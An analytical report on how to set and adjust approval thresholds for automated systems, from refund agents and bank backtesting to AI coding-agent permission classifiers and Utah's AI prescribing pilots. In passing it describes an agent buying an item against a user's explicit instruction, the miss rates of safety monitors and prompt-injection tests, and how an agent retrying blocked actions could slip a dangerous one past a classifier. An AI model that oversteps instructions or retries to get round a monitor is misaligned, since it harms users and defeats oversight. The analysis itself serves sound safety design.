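| 600 | 0 | 0.5% | $1,500 |
| 600 | 1 | About 0.8% | About $950 |
| 600 | 2 | About 1.05% | About $715 |

The company already assumed an error rate of 2%, so 150 clean cases leave the threshold at $375. The company would need 600 clean cases to raise it to $1,500. One error among the 600 would lower the threshold to about $950, and the company would then need about 350 more clean cases to get back to $1,500.

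The confidence level also affects the result. At 99% confidence, 600 clean cases support a threshold of only about $980.

These figures assume that the checks find every error. If the checkers were ordinary reviewers who miss one error in five, a clean record shows only that they would correct fewer than 0.5% of refunds. That share is p × q in the cost rule, so the threshold is $6 / 0.005 = $1,200.

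The company should also fix the number of cases in advance, or count its whole record, instead of starting again after each error. An agent with a 1% error rate will eventually get 600 refunds in a row right, on average after about 41,500 checked refunds, which a large company could reach within a year. If the company loosened its threshold after any run of 600, it would eventually do so for an agent that makes twice as many errors as the bound allows.

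A Bayesian calculation starts with an estimate of the error rate and updates it with new data. Suppose the company treats its earlier estimate of 2% as equivalent to 4 errors in 200 cases. After 600 clean cases, the new estimate is 4/800, or 0.5%, which again gives a threshold of $1,500. If the company treats its earlier estimate as equivalent to only 2 errors in 100 cases, the new estimate is 2/700, or about 0.29%, and the threshold rises to about $2,600.

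The Bayesian estimate is an average, as the cost rule requires, while the 95% bound is deliberately cautious. But to use the Bayesian estimate, the company has to decide how much weight to give its earlier belief, and a manager who wants a looser threshold can always argue for giving it little. The bound is harder to influence in this way, so it may be the better choice when the people who run the system also propose the threshold.

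### From small refunds to large ones

A record on small refunds may not apply to large ones, which involve different products and are more attractive to fraudsters. If only 60 of the 600 clean cases were between $375 and $1,500, the upper bound on the error rate for that range is 5%, ten times the bound for the whole record. At a 5% error rate, the threshold should be $150, so this record does not support raising it above $375.

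The company already sends every refund above $375 to a reviewer, so it can build up a record for the range it wants to approve automatically before it raises the threshold. But it can't observe in advance how customers will react. Once people learn that a $1,400 claim passes automatically, more of them may make false claims of that size. It seems safer to raise the threshold in steps, perhaps to $750 and then to $1,500, and to check a random sample of the newly automated refunds at each step.

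### Basel backtesting

Bank supervisors have a formal rule for adjusting how much they trust an automated system based on its record. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes international standards for how much capital banks must hold against losses. The standards let some banks use their own models to calculate the capital for trading risks. *Internal models approach* requires these banks to compare each day's result with the model's value at risk (VaR) for that day, at 99% confidence.

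The procedure has four steps:

1. The bank records an exception for each day on which its loss was larger than VaR.
2. It counts the exceptions over the past 250 trading days, or about a year. A sound model should produce 2.5 on average.
3. The count puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone. The current text calls the middle zone amber.
4. The zone determines a multiplier on the capital that the model requires.

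| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance for a sound model | Chance if losses exceed VaR on 2% of days | Chance if losses exceed VaR on 3% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 44% | 13% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 53% | 65% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3% | 22% |

The probabilities come from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which treats the days as independent. A sound model falls in the yellow zone by chance about one year in nine. A model that underestimates risk enough to double its expected exceptions still has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone.

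No single cutoff makes both kinds of error rare. Raising the cutoff from five exceptions to seven would reduce the chance of rejecting a sound model from 10.8% to 1.4%, but it would increase the chance of accepting a model that produces three times as many exceptions as it should from 12.8% to 37.5%. For this reason, the Basel Committee rejected a single threshold and used zones instead. In the yellow zone, the supervisor raises the capital requirement but should also invite the bank to explain its results. In the red zone, the supervisor raises the multiplier automatically and may forbid the model.

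The size of the first increase has a published rationale, which is rare among thresholds in this field. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model's VaR covers losses on only 98% of days instead of 99%. If daily results follow a normal distribution, VaR would have to be about 13% higher to cover 99%, which matches the increase from 1.50 to 1.70. The committee also considered that extreme losses are more common than a normal distribution predicts.

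Two rules make the count harder to manipulate. The bank counts exceptions once with its actual results and once with the results it would have had if it hadn't traded that day, and uses the higher count. If it can't calculate a day's result or VaR, that day counts as an exception. A broken data feed therefore can't lower the bank's count, whereas at Citigroup a missing price helped a mistaken order get through.

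A separate test for each trading desk compares the daily profit or loss from its risk model with the result of revaluing its positions. If the correlation between the two falls below 0.70, the desk loses the right to use its model and must use a standard formula. To regain that right, the desk needs a correlation above 0.80, must pass a test of how similar the two sets of results are, and must have stayed within its limit on exceptions for the past 12 months. A correlation of 0.75 is therefore enough to keep a model but not to regain one. The gap between the two thresholds stops desks from switching back and forth whenever their results fluctuate.

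### Fraud rates in EU payment law

European payment law links a threshold to an error rate. When a customer pays online, the bank or other payment provider normally has to apply strong customer authentication, which means checking two different kinds of evidence, such as a password and a code on the customer's phone. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a provider skip this step for payments that look low-risk, up to an amount that depends on the provider's fraud rate.

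| Payments up to | Highest fraud rate for cards | Highest fraud rate for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

As the European Banking Authority, or EBA, has explained, a provider that wants to skip authentication on card payments of up to €250 needs a card fraud rate of 0.06% or less. The provider works through these steps:

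1. Over 90 days, it adds up the value of all fraudulent remote payments of one type, even if it recovered the money.
2. It divides this sum by the value of all remote payments of that type, and looks up the highest amount its fraud rate allows.
3. It scores each payment in real time, and can skip authentication only if it finds no warning signs such as malware or an abnormal location.
4. If its rate rises above the limit, it reports this to the regulator immediately. After two consecutive quarters above the limit, it has to stop using the exemption in that band.
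5. It may start again after one quarter at or below the limit, once it has notified the regulator and provided evidence.

The card bands roughly follow the cost rule, under which the threshold should double when the error rate halves. The expected fraud on a payment at the limit (the amount multiplied by its fraud rate) is 13 cents at €100, 15 cents at €250 and 5 cents at €500. The first two are close, and the €500 limit is about three times stricter. For credit transfers, the expected fraud is only 1.5 to 2.5 cents. The lower figures may reflect the difficulty of getting money back after a transfer, but the regulation doesn't give a calculation.

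The fraud rate includes payments that the provider did authenticate, so a low overall rate can hide a high rate among exempt payments. Suppose a provider authenticates €95 million of card payments with a fraud rate of 0.01% and exempts €5 million with a fraud rate of 1%. Its overall rate is just under 0.06%, so it qualifies for the €250 band even though its exempt payments are a hundred times riskier than the rest. The provider must also record the fraud rate under each exemption, so a regulator that asks for those figures could see the difference.

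The same feature weakens the test for resuming the exemption. The provider authenticates payments in that band during the quarter that restores the exemption, so a low fraud rate in that quarter is evidence that authentication works, but not that the provider can safely stop using it.

The regulation required the EBA to review these fraud rates by March 2021, but they were unchanged in the September 2023 version. A replacement is now close. The final compromise text of a new Payment Services Regulation (Council of the EU, 2026) contains no fraud rates but gives the EBA a year after the law enters into force to draft new standards. The EBA would have to define a low-risk payment and specify how to calculate fraud rates, including how to divide fraud between the payer's provider and the merchant's.

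*Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, but that Parliament still had to vote. According to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force. So the current bands will probably stay in use until at least 2028.

### Switching between levels of inspection

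Factories faced this problem long before software companies. A buyer who receives a delivery, or lot, of 1,000 parts usually inspects a random sample and accepts or rejects the whole lot based on the results. ISO 2859-1, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), adjusts the strictness of inspection to the supplier's recent results. The standard can also cover data, records and administrative procedures (ISO, 1999), so the refund company could treat each week's refunds as a lot.

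SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* sets out when inspection changes:

| Current inspection | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 of 5 or fewer consecutive lots rejected | Tightened inspection |
| Tightened | 5 consecutive lots accepted | Normal inspection |
| Tightened | 5 lots rejected | Stop inspecting and accepting lots under the scheme |
| Normal | Switching score of at least 30 | Reduced inspection |
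| Reduced | 1 lot rejected | Normal inspection |

Each good lot adds two or three points to the supplier's switching score, and a poor lot resets the score to zero. A supplier therefore needs at least ten good lots in a row to qualify for reduced inspection, and loses that status if one lot is rejected.

To see how well these rules separate good suppliers from bad ones, suppose the buyer inspects 80 parts from each lot. The buyer accepts the lot if at most two of them are defective under normal inspection, or at most one under tightened inspection. The table compares a supplier with 1% defective parts and one with 3%.

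| | 1% defective | 3% defective |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that normal inspection accepts a lot | 95% | 57% |
| Chance of moving to tightened inspection within five lots | 2% | 72% |
| Chance that tightened inspection accepts a lot | 81% | 30% |
| Chance of returning to normal after the next five lots | 35% | 0.3% |

Under these rules, a series of poor samples is much more conclusive than a single one. The bad supplier is likely to face tightened inspection quickly and unlikely to leave it. The good supplier rarely faces it, but may take some time to leave, because tightened inspection rejects about one in five of its lots. It has about a 12% chance of reaching five rejections before five acceptances in a row.

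The third edition of the standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), adds a further reward called skip-lot inspection. If both the producer and the product qualify, the buyer leaves some randomly chosen lots uninspected. Random choice matters because a producer who knew which lots the buyer would skip could put the worst parts in them.

### How the rules compare

| | Basel backtesting | EU payment exemption | ISO 2859-1 |
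|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures? | The bank, under supervision | The provider, with a yearly audit | Usually the buyer or an inspector |
| When does it tighten? | At the fifth exception in 250 days | After two consecutive quarters above the limit | After 2 rejections in 5 or fewer lots |
| When does it loosen? | When old exceptions drop out of the 250-day count | After one quarter at or below the limit | After 5 accepted lots, or at least 10 good ones for reduced inspection |
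| What if there is little data? | The bank uses a standard formula | The law sets no minimum number of payments | The buyer uses a separate plan for isolated lots |

Unlike a buyer inspecting parts, who has no reason to overlook defects, banks and payment providers save money when their measurements of their own performance look good, so their rules depend on outside checks. Under the European Commission's regulation, an external auditor must examine the provider's method and fraud rates in the first year and at least every three years after that. In the years between, an operationally independent internal auditor may do it.

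Basel backtesting can tighten within days if markets are bad enough, but an exception stays in the count for a year. EU payment law is slower to tighten than to relax, since a provider loses the exemption after two consecutive bad quarters and regains it after one good quarter. A provider whose fraud rate is above the limit every other quarter therefore never loses the exemption. The delay protects providers from losing the exemption over one unusual quarter, but a longer measuring period could do the same without making the exemption so easy to regain.

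The rules differ most for an organization with little data. A supervisor can approve a bank's model only after a one-year report on the model's performance, and until then the bank holds the capital that the standard formula requires. ISO's switching rules work only for a long enough series of lots. For single lots, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1985), since superseded, offered plans that usually kept the buyer's risk of accepting a bad lot below 10%.

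Under the payment rules, a small provider can qualify for an exemption band through luck. Suppose it handles 10,000 card payments averaging €50 in a quarter and finds no fraud. Its measured fraud rate is zero, so it qualifies for the €500 band, where the limit is 0.01%. But the 95% upper bound on its rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03% of payments. It would need about 30,000 payments without fraud to bring that bound down to the limit. A single €100 fraud would raise its measured rate to 0.02%, which is over the limit, so one payment could determine whether it qualifies in a given quarter.

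### Contactless payments in the UK

Britain has recently moved away from a fixed limit on contactless card payments. These don't require a PIN, so limits on the amount are the main protection against a thief with a stolen card. According to Linklaters' *FCA suggests relaxing contactless payment limits*, the rules allowed up to £100 in one payment and separately capped the cumulative total. The EU limits a single payment to €50 and requires authentication again once a customer has passed both €150 in total and five payments in a row.

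Since 19 March 2026, British banks and payment providers with strong fraud controls have been able to set their own contactless limit, according to Lewis Silkin's *Contactless payments* (2026). The FCA's *Greater flexibility to be given for setting future contactless limits* gives inflation, changing consumer demand and new technology as reasons for the change. The FCA also encourages firms to let customers set a lower limit or turn contactless payments off.

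A bank's judgment about its payment limit is more trustworthy than Citigroup's was about its trading limits. Banks still have to refund customers for unauthorized payments, so a bank that sets its limit too high pays for most of the resulting fraud. It also knows its fraud losses better than a regulator does. Customers still have to report a stolen card and wait for the refund, which is a good argument for letting them choose a lower limit.

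The British approach has no automatic way to tighten the threshold again when fraud rises. FCA guidance, as summarized by Lewis Silkin, warns that a significant rise in fraud could indicate that a firm's payments no longer qualify for the exemption. But "significant" is a matter of judgment, and a bank and its regulator may disagree for months about whether a particular rise is large enough. The EU's bands for online payments at least specify the fraud rate at which a provider has to stop using an exemption.

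The change may have little effect at first. The FCA expected most firms to keep their existing limits for the foreseeable future. That could mean £100 was close to the right number, or that no bank wanted to be the first to raise it.

### Why tightening should usually be faster

Setting a threshold too high usually doesn't cost the same as setting it too low. Suppose the refund company has raised its threshold to $1,500 and isn't sure whether the agent's error rate is still 0.5% or has risen to 4%. Reviewing a $1,000 refund costs $6. If the error rate is still 0.5%, the review prevents a loss of $4 on average, so the company wastes $2. If the rate has risen to 4%, the review prevents a loss of $32 on average, so skipping it costs the company a net $26. Wrongly skipping the review therefore costs 13 times as much as doing it unnecessarily. On these figures, the company should review the refund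 even if it thinks there is only a 10% chance that the error rate has risen.

A company can also detect a decline with far fewer cases than it needs to establish good performance. It takes 600 error-free cases to support an error rate of 0.5%, but if the company checks 100 refunds and finds three errors, it already has good reason to doubt that rate. An agent with a 0.5% error rate would make three or more errors in 100 cases only 1.4% of the time.

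However, a company can tighten a threshold too quickly. An agent with a 0.5% error rate has a 39% chance of making at least one error in any 100 refunds. A company that returned to $375 after every error would have its threshold there most of the time, and staff would stop taking the changes seriously. One remedy is to use different numbers for tightening and loosening, as Basel does with its correlations of 0.70 and 0.80. The company could lower the threshold after three errors in 100 cases and raise it again only after 600 new cases with no errors.

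Tightening quickly also requires reviewers. Suppose the company pays 1,000 refunds a month, of which 200 are above $375 and 30 are above $1,500. Lowering the threshold back to $375 immediately increases reviews from 30 to 200 a month. If the company has let its reviewers go, it will either delay refunds or rush the reviews just when errors are most common. The company should therefore spend part of the money it saves by loosening on keeping some reviewers available.

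Fast tightening is harder to justify when the tightening itself does damage. In a financial crisis, many banks may have their fifth exception in the same week. If they all then need more capital, some may sell assets into a falling market and make the crisis worse. This is another argument for the yellow zone, where a supervisor can judge whether the exceptions came from a faulty model or a bad month in the markets.

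### When the system changes

If the company replaces the refund agent, or a vendor updates the AI model behind it, the 600 clean cases become weaker evidence of how reliable the current system is. ISO's standard is stricter. It applies separately to each producer and each production process, so a supplier who moves to a new process can't rely on the old one's results.

Starting from zero is often too strict for software, because many updates change very little. A compromise is to count old cases at a reduced weight. If the company counts each old case as a quarter of a new one, its 600 clean cases are worth 150. The bound goes back to 2% and the threshold to $375, and the company needs 450 clean cases with the new version to return to $1,500, instead of the 600 it would need if it discarded the whole record.

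The weight is a matter of judgment, but the company can test it by running the new version on the old refunds. Suppose the new version makes the same decision on 580 of the 600 refunds. Those decisions are still right, so reviewers only need to check the other 20, where the new decision may also be acceptable. If they find no errors, the new version has a clean record on all 600.

That test is much easier than collecting new cases, but if the developer used the old refunds to build the new version, it will do better on them than on new ones. Old refunds also don't show how it will handle new products or new kinds of fraud. Changes outside the system can make its record out of date too, so when the company starts selling in another country, it should give that record less weight, even if the software stays the same.

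Results measured with an old version of a scoring tool, such as the mammography software, need the same discount.

### Less review, less evidence

Loosening a threshold also reduces the data that would reveal a decline in reliability. Suppose the refund agent's error rate rises from 0.5% to 2%. With a threshold of $375, reviewers read 200 refunds a month and catch about three errors, so the company notices within weeks. With a threshold of $1,500, they read only 30 and catch about one error every two months, so it would take about six months to catch three. In that time, about 1,000 refunds between $375 and $1,500 would pass without review, and about 20 of them would be wrong.

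Customers rarely report that they received too much money, so complaints won't reveal most of those errors. Banks have an advantage because they see their trading results every day, whatever capital multiplier applies. Payment providers hear about most unauthorized payments from the customers who lost money. Errors are hardest to detect where a reviewer is the only person likely to notice them.

The company can keep some of the evidence by reviewing a random sample of the refunds it has released. Raising the threshold to $1,500 saves 170 reviews a month, or $1,020. If the company spends a fifth of that money on random checks of refunds in the same range, reviewers read 64 refunds a month instead of 30. At a 2% error rate, they would find three errors in about three months instead of six.

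A company that checks few decisions can also react to fewer errors. Under ISO's rules, two rejected lots end normal inspection, but only one is needed to end reduced inspection, which typically uses smaller samples. Similarly, while its threshold is $1,500, the refund company could investigate every error that reviewers find and lower the threshold if a second one follows within a month. An agent with a 0.5% error rate would rarely trigger this rule, since reviewers would catch only about one error every four months.

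## Limits on what AI agents may do without approval

The refund agent takes one kind of action, and the company knows the amount before the agent pays it. Many commercial agents can also delete files, send emails or renew prescriptions, and most of these actions have no price to compare with a limit. Developers and regulators therefore also base thresholds on other criteria, such as the type of action, the number of blocked attempts, or the number of patients an agent has treated.

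### Spending limits

A limit on an agent works only if whoever takes the payment can see it, as Luitel (2026) shows in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*. In Luitel's example, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop sees a valid login because the user gave the agent access to the account weeks earlier, but the instruction not to buy stays with the company that runs the agent.

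In the design that Luitel proposes, a purchase goes through four steps:

1. The company that runs the agent turns the request into explicit limits, and the user approves them.
2. The company signs a digital record that ties these limits to the user's account, the agent and the task.
3. The shop checks the purchase against the record before it takes payment.
4. If the agent passes the work to a second agent, the original limits still apply.

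Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does part of this by recording the limits a user has approved, in records called mandates. The user picks the number, so there is no official reasoning behind it, but the cost rule still applies. If checking a purchase takes effort worth 50 cents, the agent gets 2% of purchases wrong, and the user catches 80% of the mistakes, then purchases above about $31 should require the user's approval. If a wrong purchase can be returned for a fifth of its price, the threshold rises to about $156.

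AP2 doesn't determine who pays when an agent exceeds its limits. If the agent's developer had to refund such purchases, it would have a reason to set cautious limits itself. A US Senate bill from July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. The bill would also direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to identify or develop ways to verify that a user gave an agent authority.

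### Permission settings in coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user before it ran a command or changed a file. In a newer setting called auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this works:

1. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without review. The user can inspect and undo these edits later.
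2. For most other actions, the classifier makes a quick decision to allow or block. If it would block, it reconsiders with more careful reasoning.
3. If it still blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way.
4. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages the agent has read. It therefore cannot approve an action because of the agent's arguments or the text of a hostile page.

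Anthropic reports that, on 10,000 real actions, the quick decision alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, while the full procedure blocked 0.4%. But the full procedure let through 17% of dangerous actions, compared with 6.6% for the quick decision alone. If an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions and 10 dangerous ones, the second look prevents 810 false alarms and lets through about one more dangerous action. It is therefore worthwhile if missing a dangerous action does less harm than roughly 780 false alarms. A false alarm usually means only one retry. Anthropic doesn't say how much harm it assumed either error does. The 17% also comes from only 52 examples, so the true share could be between about 9% and 30%.

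Anthropic gives no reason for the limits of three and 20 either. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, three independent false alarms in a row would happen about once in 16 million tries, so three blocks in a row almost certainly have a common cause. The limit of 20 is harder to defend for long sessions, because an agent would reach it through false alarms alone after about 5,000 reviewed actions. A limit on the share of blocked actions would suit those sessions better.

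Cursor, another programming tool, has a similar system. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Previously, some of Cursor's business customers had about 40% of actions blocked. These figures show that the system interrupts people less, but they don't measure how many dangerous actions it misses.

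### How often people approve

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had earlier reported 93%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work, which suggests they read plans more closely than single commands.

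Anthropic compared human reviewers with a classifier by showing 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each among ordinary requests. The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers stopped only 6 commands that the classifier had allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%. Reviewer fatigue played a part, since testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

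The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. The gap may be smaller in real work, but it is so large that it probably wouldn't disappear. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People who choose manual approval may do riskier work, which could explain some of that difference.

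Anthropic also hired a firm, Trajectory Labs, to test whether hidden instructions in web pages and other content could hijack the agent. None of the 720 attempts, which covered 72 scenarios ten times each, succeeded in auto mode. The upper bound on the error rate is therefore 0.4% if repeated attempts are independent, but about 4% if a scenario always gives the same result. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that automatic review is better than constant requests for approval. But he wants more independent confirmation, and he doubts that any version could stop a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of running tests.

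Many users had already loosened the limits themselves. By June 2026, about half of the users of the command-line version had written a standing rule to allow certain commands, and many of these rules let the agent run almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. An organization that compares auto mode with careful human review is therefore using the wrong baseline for many of its staff.

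Users also loosen limits as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose above 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible, but users also have more occasions to interrupt an agent that runs without approval. Interrupting is a poor substitute for approval when the user can't undo the agent's last action, such as emailing a customer.

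### Guidance for organizations

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sets approval requirements by type of action in its guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*. An agent may read data without approval, but it needs one reviewer for low-risk changes and stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. If nobody responds in time, the system should normally block the action. AWS also advises against standing approvals for a whole type of action, which many Claude Code users had given.

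Unlike the coding companies, AWS wants fixed rules to classify the risk, with an AI model as at most an extra input, because hostile text could cause a model to classify a harmful request as harmless. Anthropic reduces that danger by hiding such text from its classifier. Cursor's classifier can open files to check what a program would do, which helps it assess the program but may expose it to hostile instructions. Fixed rules are harder to manipulate, but they can't determine whether a user who wrote "clean up my branches" also meant to delete the shared copies. It makes sense to use fixed rules for the few actions that an agent must never take without approval, and a classifier for the rest.

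The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) recommends a written authorization for each use of an agent, listing what the agent may do, which actions need approval and what evidence would justify giving it more authority. Organizations may add limits on spending, cost per task or how often the agent acts. An agent that works for another agent gets only the permissions that both have, so if one may spend $100 and the other $500, the limit is $100. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the World Economic Forum cites, also sets different expectations for different settings, particularly where no single party controls an agent's identity and permissions.

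| Source | Measured quantity | Who picks the limit? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Terms of a purchase | The user | The user's own preference |
| Claude Code | Blocked actions, 3 in a row or 20 in total | Anthropic | None for the numbers |
| AWS | Type of action | The organization using the agent | People who review everything stop reading |
| World Economic Forum | Risk, spending, rate of use | The organization using the agent | Exposure should be in proportion to expected value |

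The last two explain why an organization should have limits but leave it to work out the numbers.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has approved some of the most specific limits for AI agents. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend certain licensing rules, initially for a year, for companies that want to test an AI product. Three of these companies use AI to prescribe medicine, and in each pilot doctors review less as the number of cases grows.

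| Pilot | Doctor approves first | Doctor reviews afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals of 192 common drugs | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion, renewals of psychiatric drugs | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |
| Nolla Health, new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Sample each week |

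The Doctronic figures come from the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The Legion figures come from a fact sheet by the same department. The figures for Nolla, which started in October 2026, come from Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

All three designs also escalate individual cases or restrict what the AI can prescribe. Doctronic's system refers a patient to a doctor if pharmacy records show a different dose, and the patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor. Legion's system refers a patient to a doctor at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. Nolla's can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

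Doctronic proposed its own stages, and the state wrote them into the agreement without a supporting calculation. Legion's stages use the same numbers, 250 and 1,000, so one design was probably modeled on the other. Nolla's lower numbers are reasonable if a wrong acne cream does less harm than a wrong heart drug. But its system also has to choose a treatment, while the other two only continue one that a clinician has already prescribed.

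Cost may also have influenced the numbers. Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that Doctronic charges $4 per renewal. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, $4 pays for about a minute and a half of review, so the company can't afford to keep having doctors check every case.

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot in April 2026, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The board said the state should have consulted it, but the state declined to end the pilot, KSL reports in *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the state's approach flawed. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law, considers the safeguards meaningful, according to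 Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. TechTarget reports that she also finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability when its errors injure patients.

### What 100 or 500 clean cases can establish

The error-rate bound shows how much each stage could prove if doctors found no errors at all.

| Cases without an error | 95% bound if doctors catch every error | 95% bound if they catch 80% |
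|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3.7% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.3% |

After 100 cases without a mistake, Nolla could still be making a mistake with one patient in 33. That may be acceptable for acne creams, particularly since doctors still check every prescription up to the 500th patient. But in the second stage, the patient may already have used the medicine by the time a doctor sees the mistake. Even 500 patients are too few to reveal rare harms. If one patient in 2,000 has a serious reaction that the system should have foreseen, there is a 78% chance that none of the first 500 will have one.

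Doctronic's 250 patients are spread over many more drugs. If patients asked for all 192 equally often, doctors would see each drug only once or twice before the system began to act alone. Five of the drugs prevent blood clots, and renewing one wrongly can cause serious bleeding. With equal demand, only six or seven of the patients would be taking one of these five. The agreement counts patients overall, although Mondaq describes the first stage as 250 renewals for each class of drug, which would be much stronger evidence.

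Legion is the only one of the three with a published pass mark. Doctors must agree with the system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, so they can disagree at most 4 times in the first stage and 9 times in the second. If doctors disagree with a system 3% of the time, it has about a 13% chance of passing the first stage and almost no chance of passing the second. If they disagree 1% of the time, the chances are 89% and 46%. Together, the two tests distinguish these systems fairly well, but the second does so only after the prescriptions have gone out.

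A system can have a high rate of agreement with doctors without identifying any unsafe renewals. If doctors would refuse one request in 200, a system that approved everything would agree with them 99.5% of the time and would probably pass both stages. Doctronic has to report agreement on approvals and refusals separately, but that wouldn't reveal such a system, because it never refuses anything. A better measure is the share of the doctors' refusals that the system also refuses. Utah could add test cases in which the right answer is to refuse, since there would be too few real refusals to measure this well.

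Doctronic was still in its first stage when its first five months of results came out. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that its system generally agreed with doctors, but the sample was small and Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing. The state has begun an independent review, and in October it announced partnerships with outside evaluators for its pilots, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements*. If the first 250 patients take more than five months, the next 1,000 would take more than 20 at the same pace. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more, so the third stage might never begin.

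If a decline does begin, a 5% sample will be slow to reveal it. With 1,000 renewals a month and an error rate of 1%, doctors would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one error each month, compared with 63% for a 10% sample.

The state and the company can change the stages. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla, requires all parties to sign any amendment. Utah can also end the Doctronic agreement at any time, but it would be easier to use a rule that returned the company to an earlier stage after a set number of errors.

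### Why agents are harder to limit

The World Economic Forum warns that a single flaw in a model can spread across all the agents an organization has built on it. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a purchasing agent, each with a daily limit of $500. If one copy goes wrong each day, the company loses at most $500 a day. If all the copies share a fault that appears one day in 1,000, the average loss is the same, but the company loses $500,000 in one day. The limit on each copy doesn't prevent that, so the company also needs a limit on the copies' total spending.

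Shared faults also make a clean record weaker evidence. If n cases come in batches of m, and errors within a batch have a correlation of ρ, the record is worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With a correlation of only 0.01, 600 clean refunds from a single day are worth about 86 independent ones, which raises the error-rate bound from 0.5% to about 3.5%. If the company checks 30 refunds a day for 20 days instead, the record is worth about 465 cases and the bound is about 0.65%. Spreading the checks over more days costs nothing extra.

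Agents also take many small steps, and the risk adds up even when nobody splits an action on purpose. If each action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance of harm is about 1% in a session of 10 actions but 63% in a session of 1,000. With a classifier that blocks 83% of harmful actions, the longer session still has about a 16% chance. Sessions also now run longer without a check by the user. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as under the previous default.

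A third difficulty is that a developer can replace the model overnight. Utah bases its stages on the number of patients treated, regardless of which version of the system treated them, and Doctronic plans to use clinical outcomes in further training. Its 1,251st patient may therefore get a version that doctors have hardly checked. The World Economic Forum recommends tying test results to a specific configuration and requiring new evidence whenever an agent gets more tools or authority. If a classifier approves the agent's actions, updates to the classifier also need new evidence, because a worse classifier lets more errors through even if the agent hasn't changed.

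### Consistency and guessing

Two agents with the same average accuracy can need different thresholds. Suppose both get 90% of refunds right. The first fails only on gift cards, which make up 10% of claims, so the company can send those claims to a reviewer and automate the rest. The second fails at random on one claim in ten, so there is no category to escalate. If it handled the same claim ten times, it would have only a 35% chance of getting it right every time.

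Inconsistency also matters in classifiers that approve actions. While testing Cursor's classifier, Gomes and McPeak ran the same case repeatedly and looked for mixed results, such as six approvals and four blocks, which usually meant that their instructions to the classifier were unclear. If a classifier is inconsistent, an agent that can retry will often get a blocked action approved. For example, if a dangerous action has a 60% chance of approval on each attempt and a person takes over after three blocks in a row, the action has a 94% chance of being approved before the person takes over.

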